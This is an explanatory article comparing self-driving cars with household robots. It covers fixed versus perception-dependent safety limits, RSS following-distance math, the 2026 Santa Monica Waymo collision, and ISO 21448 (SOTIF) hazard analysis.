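# Automated driving as a precedent for household robots whose safety depends on learned perception

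## Fixed limits and limits set by what a machine sees

In automated driving, software steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle for some or all of a trip. Newer household robots have at least one arm, move around a home and do chores such as folding laundry or clearing a table. These vehicles and robots are all strong enough to hurt somebody, and they depend on learned perception, which is software trained on data, usually a neural network, that turns sensor signals into a description of the scene. Engineers therefore set bounds, which are limits on what a machine may do at a given moment, such as a top speed, a maximum force or a minimum distance from a person.

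Some limits on a machine stay fixed whatever its cameras detect, while others change with the scene it perceives. Self-driving cars use limits of the second kind, going faster when the road looks clear. They have carried the public without a driver since 2020, whereas household robots are only now reaching their first homes. Does the experience with cars justify letting a kitchen robot set its own speed, force or reach by what it perceives?

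### Sense, plan, act

Engineers usually describe such machines as a loop with three stages: sense, plan, act. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) uses nearly the same words for machines ranging from cars to surgical robots and mining equipment.

Automated cars sense their surroundings with cameras, and many also use radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Perception software turns the signals into something like a list of objects, with the position, direction, speed and probable type of each, such as a cyclist. The planning software uses the list to choose a path and a speed. Motors and brakes then carry out the plan, and the loop repeats many times a second.

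Learned perception does two jobs in the first stage. One is geometry, meaning where things are and how they move, and a laser scanner can do much of this without training. The other is scene understanding, which means identifying what things are and what that implies. A scanner can detect a surface at 1.8 metres, but it takes a trained model to label that surface as a toddler. The label matters because toddlers change direction without warning and put their hands on things. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper on AI systems with physical bodies, gives the household example of a humanoid that might not work out that a full glass of milk will slide off a tilted table. The robot could make this mistake even if it had located the glass exactly.

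Some newer robots do not clearly separate sensing from planning. Perlo and colleagues describe vision-language-action models as treating control as a prediction problem, in which the model takes a sequence of image and text fragments and predicts the next item, which may be a movement. Such a model can go from pictures to arm motion without producing an explicit list of objects. This makes the robot harder to limit, because a rule like "slow down within two metres of a child" needs some output that represents the child. The model can also misidentify something in view and then produce a plausible but unsafe plan based on the mistake.

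### Two ways to bound a machine

The older kind of limit is the safety-rated limit, which dedicated hardware and software enforce whatever the rest of the machine does. These parts are built and assessed to a stated reliability. For example, if an arm's speed is capped at 0.25 metres per second, a sensor measures how fast the joints turn, and a simple circuit compares the reading with the cap and cuts the power if it is too high. None of this depends on detecting whether a person is in the room.

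In the newer approach, software computes the limit from what the robot perceives. Suppose, for illustration, that a second arm may move at 1 metre per second when its perception system detects nobody within reach, but must slow to 0.25 metres per second when it detects someone. Most of the time this arm does its chores up to four times as fast as the first, and when everything works it moves just as slowly near people.

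If perception misses a child who has crawled up to the counter, the first arm hits the child at 0.25 metres per second at most, because its speed cap doesn't depend on detecting anyone. The second arm is still moving at 1 metre per second, because its software treats the space as empty. Energy grows with the square of speed (½mv²), so an arm with 5 kilograms of moving mass hits with 2.5 joules at the higher speed and about 0.16 joules at the lower, a sixteenfold difference. Whether either impact injures the child depends on what the hand is holding and where it hits.

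The fixed speed limit is v ≤ v_cap, where v_cap is a constant. The computed limit is v ≤ f(ŝ), where ŝ is the scene as the machine perceives it. The safe limit is f(s), where s is the actual scene. If f(ŝ) is larger than f(s), the computed limit allows unsafe speeds. The planner cannot detect this directly, because an empty room and a room with an undetected child give it the same input. If f(ŝ) is smaller than f(s), for example because perception labels a shadow as a person, the machine only moves more slowly than it needs to.

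The two bounds therefore require different evidence. To justify the cap, an engineer has to show that a speed sensor, a comparison and a power switch will work. These parts have known failure rates and can be tested in a laboratory. The computed bound requires evidence that perception is good enough across all the scenes the machine will meet, including those nobody anticipated.

Designers of automated cars have little choice but to accept limits that depend on what the car detects. A car slow enough to be harmless to any pedestrian it failed to detect would move at a crawl, and nobody would ride in it. Exponent points out that software cannot make a vehicle brake harder than its speed, its mass and the grip of the road allow. At speed, detecting a pedestrian late can therefore be as bad as not detecting them at all.

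Real machines use both kinds of limit. Developers of automated vehicles add speed restrictions and operating boundaries to the limits physics imposes, according to Exponent, and makers of industrial arms limit torque, speed and force to protect nearby workers. But a car's fixed maximum speed is typically far above the speed at which it can kill someone, so protecting pedestrians depends mostly on perception. Some devices fall in between, such as a laser scanner that stops a robot when anything enters a marked zone. These devices use sensing without learning, and robot standards have long had ways to grade this kind of sensing.

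Fixed limits also have an important weakness in a home, because people set them with a particular harm in mind, usually a blow or a squeeze. A speed cap protects much less against a knife, and almost not at all against boiling water or a bottle of bleach left within a child's reach. To prevent those harms, even a very slow robot has to know what it is holding and who is nearby, so it still needs scene understanding.

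### Harm with and without a fault

Safety engineers have separate names for the ways these two limits go wrong. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk caused by faults in electronics or software. If the speed sensor on the capped arm breaks and the arm speeds up, that is a functional safety problem. The traditional remedies are better parts, duplicate parts and circuits that stop the arm when they fail.

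A functional insufficiency is a gap in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. A typical example is a robot that misses a crawling child because its network was trained on too few images of crawling children from above, although the camera, computer and code all worked as designed. The gap can also lie in the specification, as when nobody wrote down that a kitchen floor might be wet. Duplicating parts helps little, because a second copy of the same network will miss the same child when given the same image.

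Exponent adds a third heading for risks specific to AI, including biased data and variable model behaviour. This heading is hard to separate from the second, because a biased training set harms people by leaving a gap in performance, which the term "functional insufficiency" already covers.

A claim that perception is good enough must specify the conditions it covers. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. For a car, it may list certain roads, speeds and weather. The consultancy Exponent gives the example of a mobile robot designed for a mapped warehouse aisle. Its developers might test it for the lighting, floor condition and traffic expected there, and for how close workers come, but not for a loading dock. Exponent also says a maker can exclude conditions such as wet floors and untrained users through instructions, warnings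 and controls. This is workable in a warehouse with a shift manager. But a family kitchen has wet floors and untrained users most days, so an ODD that left them out would exclude much of the use people buy the robot for. A robot that is supposed to stop when it leaves its ODD must also detect that it has left, often with the same cameras it uses to perceive its surroundings.

### Who is watching

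How much rests on perception also depends on whether a person stands ready to correct it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and two of them matter most here. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, explains them in plain terms in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2 the system assists, but a human driver must stay alert and be ready to take over at all times; General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are on the market today. At Level 4 the automation does all the driving under certain conditions with no human supervision. Those conditions are the ODD. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, is at Level 4. (Level 3 cars, which are very rare, drive themselves in set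 conditions but need someone in the seat who can step in on request. Level 5, driving anywhere without human input, does not yet exist.)

Only Level 4 cars count as a precedent here, because they show what happens when learned perception sets the limits and nobody in the vehicle is there to catch a mistake. In a Level 2 car, the driver also watches the road, so a good safety record may owe as much to the driver as to the software. The same may be true of a bad record, since, as IIHS notes, supervising is monotonous, attention fades and many drivers trust the system too much.

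Sources disagree about how far that experience applies to household robots. Exponent calls road transport a useful "proving ground or roadmap" for robots in other settings, including homes, though the firm also sells advice on applying it that way. Perlo and colleagues judge existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient for the wider class of embodied AI. These positions are less opposed than they sound, because Exponent is discussing engineering methods while Perlo and colleagues are discussing law. Manufacturers can use a method in household robots before any rule requires it.

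### Household robots in late 2026

An analyst cited in *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) estimated that 16,500 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, most of them to factories, research labs and education rather than homes. A few household models are on sale, however. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) lists machines from LG and Weave Robotics and describes them as products for early adopters. Weave's Isaac 1 costs $8,000 (Morgan, 2026, *Forget the LG CLOiD*). The cheaper Nori A3 costs $1,688, and its maker planned a second batch of just 100 for the autumn (Ghoshal, 2026, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*).

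The best-known model is probably NEO, from 1X. The company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), offered it for $20,000 or $499 a month, with US deliveries from 2026. At the end of November 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. still listed no confirmed delivery to a customer. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus robot to customers in late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (Poultney, 2026) reported that the co-president of Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, expects its Iron robot to be in homes in one to two years.

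Trials give a better idea of what the robots can do:

- In autumn 2026 the US company Sunday put its robot Memo into 20 homes that were new to it. Over several weeks, 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reported, Memo did 121 folding jobs covering 1,860 garments, had no hardware failures and ran without remote control for 99.8% of the working time.
- Figure, another US company, tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a version without pretraining on the company's dataset of human behaviour, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.
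- A company in Wuhan announced a free trial of 100 SeeLight S1 robots in ordinary Chinese households. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) gave the third quarter as the start date, while Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, wrote in June that the robots had already entered household testing. The promotional video has the S1 stir-frying tomatoes and eggs.

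These numbers measure success at chores, not safety. A trial may fail with no harm beyond a crumpled towel, or succeed despite a near miss that nobody recorded. Memo's clean hardware record suggests that faults are rare, but it would not reveal a functional insufficiency.

Supervision of household robots varies and does not correspond exactly to the driving levels. For chores NEO does not know, owners can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, and DeGeurin describes a person in a virtual-reality headset controlling the robot. During such a session, a human interprets the scene through the robot's cameras. Notebookcheck found that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch, so a buyer could not tell how often a human would be doing this. Sunday's 99.8% is the share of time when nobody was steering the robot. It does not show whether somebody was watching, since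 a Level 2 car can also go for an hour without a touch on the wheel while its driver supervises.

NEO's body does provide a kind of fixed limit. The robot weighs 30 kilograms, and Jang and colleagues describe a soft polymer covering and tendon-driven joints meant to soften contact. This protection does not depend on what the cameras detect, but it does not extend to the robot's load, which can weigh up to 25 kilograms, or to anything hot.

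A household robot might carry a pan of hot water through a kitchen where a small child may be on the floor. A speed cap would soften a collision but would not make a scald less severe, so the child's safety would depend largely on whether the robot detects the child in time and recognises what is in the pan.

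## How perception sets a self-driving car's speed

A self-driving car depends on perception much as a robot carrying hot water does. Suppose a child stands at the kerb beside a parked van, 20 metres ahead of the car. Before the car can slow down, its software has to turn camera images and laser returns into a single number, the commanded speed.

### From sensor data to a speed

In the first step, detection, a network processes the sensor data and outputs boxes that probably contain objects, each with a position, a size and a confidence score. Developers choose a score below which the software discards a box. If they set it too high, the software may discard a box that contains a child, and every later step will treat that patch of pavement as empty. If they set it too low, the car brakes for objects that aren't there, which is also risky on a busy road. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues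 (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that inconsistent braking can make other road users hesitate or respond unpredictably.

Classification then gives each box a label, such as pedestrian, cyclist or post. Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next to estimate each object's direction and speed. If tracking loses the child behind a lamp post for half a second, it may have to start again without an estimate of the child's speed.

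Perception produces the object list described earlier. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts errors in this list into existence errors (the list omits a road user), classification errors (it labels a pedestrian as a cyclist) and state errors (it gives too low a speed).

The prediction software uses each object's label and track to estimate where it could be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with probabilities. If a child is mislabeled, the software may predict that the child will stand still. The car also estimates free space by marking which parts of the road are empty, occupied or hidden from view. It can mark a spot as occupied without identifying what is there, so it may detect an object that the classifier has no label for. The most dangerous error in this estimate is marking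 hidden ground as empty.

The planner then calculates a maximum speed for each of several constraints, such as the posted limit, the next bend, the gap to the car in front and the length of clear road, and applies the lowest. A perception error therefore changes the car's speed only if it affects the lowest maximum. For example, failing to detect a litter bin well back from the road usually doesn't change the speed.

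Some current cars, like the newer robots described earlier, combine these steps. In an end-to-end design, developers train one network, or several networks together, to turn sensor data into a planned path. Tesla and the British company Wayve have built such systems. Waymo has described a mixture of fast and slow AI models that predict what other road users will do (Jones, 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*).

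End-to-end training lets a car's speed depend on details that an object list would omit, such as a child glancing at a ball. But it makes the cause of a mistake harder to find. If a conventional car fails to slow for a child, engineers can check whether the object list included the child. An end-to-end network may have no such list, and even if its developers train it to output one, the car's path may not depend on that list.

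### Stopping within the clear distance

The simplest speed rule is that a car should be able to stop within the road it can see to be clear. If the car travels at speed v and takes t seconds to react, it covers v·t before the brakes act. It then slows at a rate b, which takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so braking adds v²/(2b). Setting the total equal to the clear distance d gives

v·t + v²/(2b) = d

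and solving for the speed gives

v = −b·t + √(b²t² + 2bd).

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, can travel at up to 12.8 m/s (46 km/h) with 20 metres clear ahead and still stop in time. With 10 metres clear, the limit is 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). If the road is wet and the car can only brake at 3 m/s², the limit for 20 metres drops to 9.6 m/s.

Perception supplies the distance d directly, but it also affects the reaction time t and the braking deceleration b. A detector that needs several frames to confirm an object lengthens t, and software that fails to detect a wet road will use too high a value of b.

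If the real clear distance is e metres shorter than the estimate d, the car still needs e metres to stop when it reaches the obstacle. It therefore hits at a speed of √(2b·e), provided it has started braking. An overestimate of 1 metre means the car hits at 3.5 m/s (12 km/h). If the software treats 20 metres as clear and a child is 10 metres away, the car is travelling at 12.8 m/s when it detects the child and hits the child at 11 m/s.

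### The following distance in RSS

A car in traffic doesn't need to treat the vehicle ahead as a wall, because that vehicle also needs room to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned this into a formal rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted to prove mathematically that a car would never cause an accident, because they thought proving it by counting miles would take far too long.

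The minimum following distance in RSS is

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) defines a_max as the maximum acceleration, b_min as the hardest comfortable braking and b_max as the hardest emergency braking. The formula covers a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car speeds up throughout its response time before braking only comfortably.

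For example, if both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a_max = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car needs about 42 metres to stop and the front car about 14, so the minimum gap is 28 metres. While the gap is larger than this, the rear car may drive freely within its limits. Once the gap is too small, the rear car must begin a predefined manoeuvre that restores safety, which *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study that formally verifies RSS, calls the "proper response".

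If both cars stay within these assumptions, the rear car cannot hit the front one. But the proof uses the positions and speeds that perception supplies, so the car can be unsafe even though the mathematics is correct. If the front car is really travelling at 10 m/s and perception reports 15 m/s, the true minimum is 36 metres, and the software will accept a gap that is 8 metres too short. If perception misses the front car altogether, the software has no v_f to put in the formula and never applies the rule.

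Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors acknowledged that their guarantee covers planning but not sensing. They proposed testing sensing separately, on recorded drives for which the right answers are known. Four years later, Hoss and colleagues reviewed the research on such tests and found no common method for running them and no agreed criterion for when perception is good enough.

Engineers can also use RSS to supervise more complex driving software. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures* describes a switch that hands control to a simple braking response when the gap becomes too small. This protects against a bad plan, but not against a missed vehicle unless the switch can detect vehicles independently.

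### Assumptions about other people

RSS requires numbers for how others will behave, such as how hard the car in front might brake. IEEE, an engineering association, addressed this in 2022 with a standard called IEEE 2846. It lists the minimum assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider in a given set of scenarios, according to the working group's web page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) describes an amendment from that month that adds more scenarios and road users.

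Developers still have to find suitable values, and a companion guide from 2025 suggests ways to do so. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) used traffic data to derive limits on how road users move in four scenarios, but left people hidden from view to future work. The scope of IEEE 2846 also excludes errors of perception and prediction, so a developer could consider every assumption in the standard and still build a car that fails to detect children.

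The choice of assumption depends on what an object is as well as where it is. Consider an object w metres to the side of the car's path, which might set off towards the path at speed u at any moment. It arrives after w/u seconds. The car can get past first if it is closer than v·w/u, and it can stop if it is farther away than v·t + v²/(2b). To leave no dangerous distance in between, the car must keep to

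v ≤ 2b(w/u − t).

(This ignores the car's length, so a child could still run into its side.)

If a post stands 2 metres from the path, u is zero because posts don't move, and the rule sets no limit. If a child stands there instead, and we assume a speed of 5 km/h as a common European crash-avoidance test does, the car may pass at 41 km/h with the same reaction time and braking as before. But *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) points out that young children can run twice as fast as the test assumes. If the child runs at 10 km/h, the car's permitted speed falls to 9.5 km/h. If that child starts only 1 metre from the path, no speed is low enough, because the child reaches the path before the car can react. A car that locates a child perfectly but labels the child as a post could therefore pass at several times the safe speed.

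The same reasoning applies to a child who might be standing behind a parked van. Graubohm and colleagues modelled a car that assumes every hidden space large enough for a person contains someone about to cross. In simulation, the car had to slow down dramatically even without worst-case assumptions. Even prudent human drivers don't usually slow down this much.

RSS is ambiguous on this point. Graubohm and colleagues found that its documentation calls such driving too defensive. Yet the documentation also says that, to avoid blame, the car must have a lower average speed than the pedestrian from the moment the pedestrian appears until the collision. They estimate that this could mean driving at less than 10 km/h past hidden areas.

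Driving past parked vans at a normal speed means accepting some chance of hitting a child. A developer makes that choice for a whole fleet, rather than for one car as a human driver does. Graubohm and colleagues argue that the choice is beyond the competence of individual developers and needs broad public agreement. All eight voting members of the IEEE group are currently companies, including Waymo and its competitor Zoox.

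### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), in March. At about 8:30 a.m., the car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo, then crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

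Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so on these figures the quick reaction made the collision much less severe.

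These speeds allow a rough estimate of what a slower approach would have changed. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² travels about 8 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph. A driver who brakes equally hard from 17 mph and hits at 14 mph after the same 8 metres must have reacted in about 0.85 seconds. The table changes only the approach speed.

| Approach speed | Car reacting in 0.5 s | Human reacting in 0.85 s |
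|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | hits at 22 mph | hits at 25 mph |
| 17 mph (actual) | hits at 6 mph | hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops 0.9 m short | hits at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | stops 2.3 m short | stops 0.3 m short |

The result for the car at 15 mph doesn't depend much on the assumed values. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop it within the same distance from any speed below √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph, whatever its reaction time. Driving about 2 mph slower would therefore probably have prevented the collision. The girl had crossed most of the car's width when it hit her, so a slower car might have given her time to get clear even without stopping. The calculation assumes that she would have appeared at the same distance in front of the slower car.

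There is disagreement about whether the car should have been going slower. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo chose the wrong comparison. Koopman says the company's human model only measures how a driver reacts once the child is visible, whereas a careful driver at school drop-off would have slowed down before that. The table supports this argument, since a human at 13 mph stops in time despite reacting more slowly than the car.

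The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school was using appropriate caution for its surroundings and keeping to posted speed limits. The document opening the investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the investigation on 9 November without giving an outcome.

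The NTSB placed the collision in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of the 15 mph zone in front of the school. Before that finding, College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* had cited the 15 mph limit to argue that the car was speeding. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* responds to the finding by arguing that the car was probably over 15 mph moments earlier. That is possible, but the published figures don't establish it. If the car began to brake about 4 metres before impact, it had some 8 metres after leaving the 15 mph zone to speed up from 15 to 17 mph, which would have required only gentle acceleration.

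The figures also don't show that the car was being careful. It was 8 mph below the posted limit, which might reflect caution around a school, but it might only have been still accelerating after the turn. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wants Waymo to release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

Waymo also has local defenders. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* quotes Leonora Camner, a parent and street-safety advocate, who regards distracted and speeding human drivers as the greater threat to children. She may well be right, but she is comparing Waymo with average drivers, while Koopman compares it with a careful one.

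The car does poorly on RSS's test for pedestrians who emerge from hiding. It would escape blame only if the girl was running faster than the car's average speed between her appearance and the impact, which was probably at least 11 mph (18 km/h). European rules put more weight on braking. As Graubohm and colleagues describe them, they require a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who steps out of a hidden area. The Waymo slowed by only about 18 km/h, but a car approaching at 15 km/h could not meet this requirement however cautious it had been.

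If Waymo's account is right, detection worked about as well as it could have. The girl was hidden until the last moment, and the only earlier warnings were the school, the queue of cars and the time of day. A car could use learned scene understanding to recognise school drop-off and slow down. It could also use a map and a clock to apply a fixed cap of 13 mph on the streets around a school at that hour, whatever the cameras detected. The cap would slow traffic a little and would work only where somebody had thought to set one.

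## ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

A safeguard such as a speed cap for school streets works only if somebody foresees the danger. ISO 21448 is the car industry's main method for finding dangers that arise even when every part of a car works as designed. The International Organization for Standardization published it as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which engineers shorten to SOTIF (ISO, 2022).

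### What ISO 26262 leaves out

An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. They then assign it a grade from A to D, with D the strictest, or a label meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. The risk that a car's computer freezes while a child crosses a city street could get a D. Engineers might then add a second processor to check the first, but as explained earlier, duplicate parts don't help when the network itself misses the child.

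ISO acknowledges that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the same assumption, that a system will be safe if it carries out its design perfectly. That is reasonable for an airbag, because engineers can specify when it should inflate. But developers train a network to recognize pedestrians because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like.

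The fault-based grades can also be misleading. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If perception mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, the car may offer the feature in the wrong place. ISO 26262 required only ordinary quality management for this hazard, partly because the driver remained responsible, but ISO 21448 required further analysis, as it does for any hazard that can injure someone and that people cannot generally control, however rarely it arises.

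### From low sun to a collision

Suppose a driverless car uses a camera and a trained network to find pedestrians. It is heading west at 50 km/h shortly before sunset. The sun shines into the lens, and a man crossing the road appears only as a thin dark shape in the glare.

In ISO's causal model, the low sun is the triggering condition. It activates a functional insufficiency, the network's poor performance on images with glare. The network doesn't detect the man, so the car keeps going at 50 km/h, which is the hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if the man is in the car's path and neither he nor anyone else can prevent the collision.

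If the car also has a radar that would make it brake for the man, the camera's weakness is dangerous only when the radar falls short too. ISO calls such a weakness a multiple-point insufficiency. If the camera works alone, its weakness is a single-point insufficiency and directly causes hazardous behaviour.

Foreseeable misuse also fits this model. A driver may trigger hazardous behaviour directly by switching on a motorway feature in town. A driver who falls asleep while supervising doesn't cause the car's mistake, but can no longer correct it.

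### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The table gives an example of each for the car with the camera.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: midday sun, in which the car finds pedestrians reliably | Area 2: low sun ahead, in which it misses them |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unusual hat that nobody has tested and that causes no trouble | Area 3: sunlight reflected by a glass building, which nobody has considered |

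Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. When a test driver discovers the problem with the glass building, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. The discovery doesn't make the car any safer, but engineers can now work on the problem. Once they have reduced the risk enough, the scenario moves to area 1.

AI can speed up the search for area 3 scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that turn conditions such as clutter or a narrow passage into layouts for a simulator. If the navigation software breaks a safety boundary in one of these layouts, engineers have found an area 3 scenario. The method can find new combinations of conditions, but it will miss any hazard that the simulator cannot represent.

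### Specification, hazards and acceptable risk

The process starts in clause 5 of the standard with a specification of what the system does, where it operates and its known weaknesses. A rare public example is SMIRK, an emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built in a simulator and described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK's radar detects objects and calculates the time to a collision. If this is less than 4 seconds, one network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image, and a second checks whether the image resembles the training data. If the first network finds a pedestrian and the image passes the second network's check and a few simple rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

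SMIRK's operational design domain covers single-lane country roads at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather "with overhead sun". The word "overhead" excludes low sun. If the developers of the driverless car specify only clear daytime weather, their car must also cope with low sun around sunrise and sunset.

In clause 6, developers identify hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues found two kinds: missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that isn't a pedestrian. They considered a missed pedestrian highly controllable because SMIRK assists a driver who can still brake. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so the same mistake is much more dangerous.

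Developers then set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the main justifications that ISO 21448 offers. A developer may argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, that the system prevents more harm than it causes, that it is at least as safe as a comparable system, or that it adds very little to people's existing risk of death.

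The standard includes a worked example for ghost braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. Unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If M is the total distance driven in a year and A is the number of such collisions, the average distance between them is

B = M/A.

For example, if a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. The car may brake for no reason at most once in that distance. This limit is strict in one way, since ghost braking often hurts nobody. But as Betschinske and colleagues point out, the comparison leaves out the rear-end collisions that an emergency brake fails to prevent.

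The developers of the driverless car might start from how often human drivers hit people when they set a limit for missed pedestrians. ISO 21448 doesn't specify a numerical limit. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts", so two companies could both follow the standard and choose very different limits.

### Triggering conditions and design changes

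Clause 7 requires a systematic search for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. Engineers examine sensors, planning software, brakes and steering, as well as likely misuse. For the camera, they might start with the height of the sun and then add a dirty windscreen, a wet, reflective road, and a pedestrian in dark clothes. Each condition may be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with the others.

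If the car's response is unacceptable, clause 8 calls for a functional modification, such as training the network on more low-sun images or adding a thermal camera.

Such changes can create new problems. For example, Borg and colleagues added a second network to SMIRK to prevent ghost braking. In the final tests, it reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. In the published results, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses involved a single figure, a construction worker who did not appear in the training images. SMIRK still met its requirement to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

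Developers can also restrict what the car does. Suppose low sun reduces the distance at which the camera finds pedestrians from 40 metres to 15. With the reaction time and braking used earlier (0.5 seconds and 6 m/s²), the highest speed from which the car can stop in time falls from 69 to 39 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h would brake but still hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

The car doesn't need learned perception to apply this restriction, because it can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading. It will sometimes slow down unnecessarily under cloud, which delays the trip but is safe. The restriction won't help with the glass building, though, because the reflected light comes from a different direction.

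SMIRK's restriction to overhead sun is much broader, and would severely limit when a car could be used on real roads. In Lund, the Swedish city where some of its developers work, the midday sun in late December is about 11 degrees above the horizon, so a car with that restriction might have to stay parked for much of the winter.

Another option in clause 8 is to hand authority to a person. This may work in a car with an attentive driver, provided the warning comes early enough. A driverless car has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the roadside. After any modification, developers update the specification and repeat the analysis, because the change can create a new hazard. For example, a car modified to slow suddenly at sunset may surprise the driver behind.

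### Tests, release and monitoring

Under clause 9, developers plan their tests and turn each acceptance criterion into measurable validation targets, such as a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

Clause 10 covers known scenarios, in which developers test the sensing, planning and braking separately and then together. For low sun, they could put dummies on a test track, measure how far away the camera detects them at different sun angles, and check that the car slows as intended.

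From 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, SMIRK's developers chose 25 that covered every pair of values. Borg and colleagues found that SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost its full speed of 16 m/s (58 km/h). SMIRK still passed, because the requirement was to start braking. A perception system can therefore meet its requirements even when the car fails to avoid harm.

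Average scores can also hide a triggering condition. If a detector finds 98% of pedestrians in normal light but only 40% in low sun, and low sun accounts for 2% of the test images, its overall score is still 96.8%. SMIRK had a milder version of this problem. With the second network in use, it found about 97% of all pedestrians in the final test images, but only 78% of those partly outside the image.

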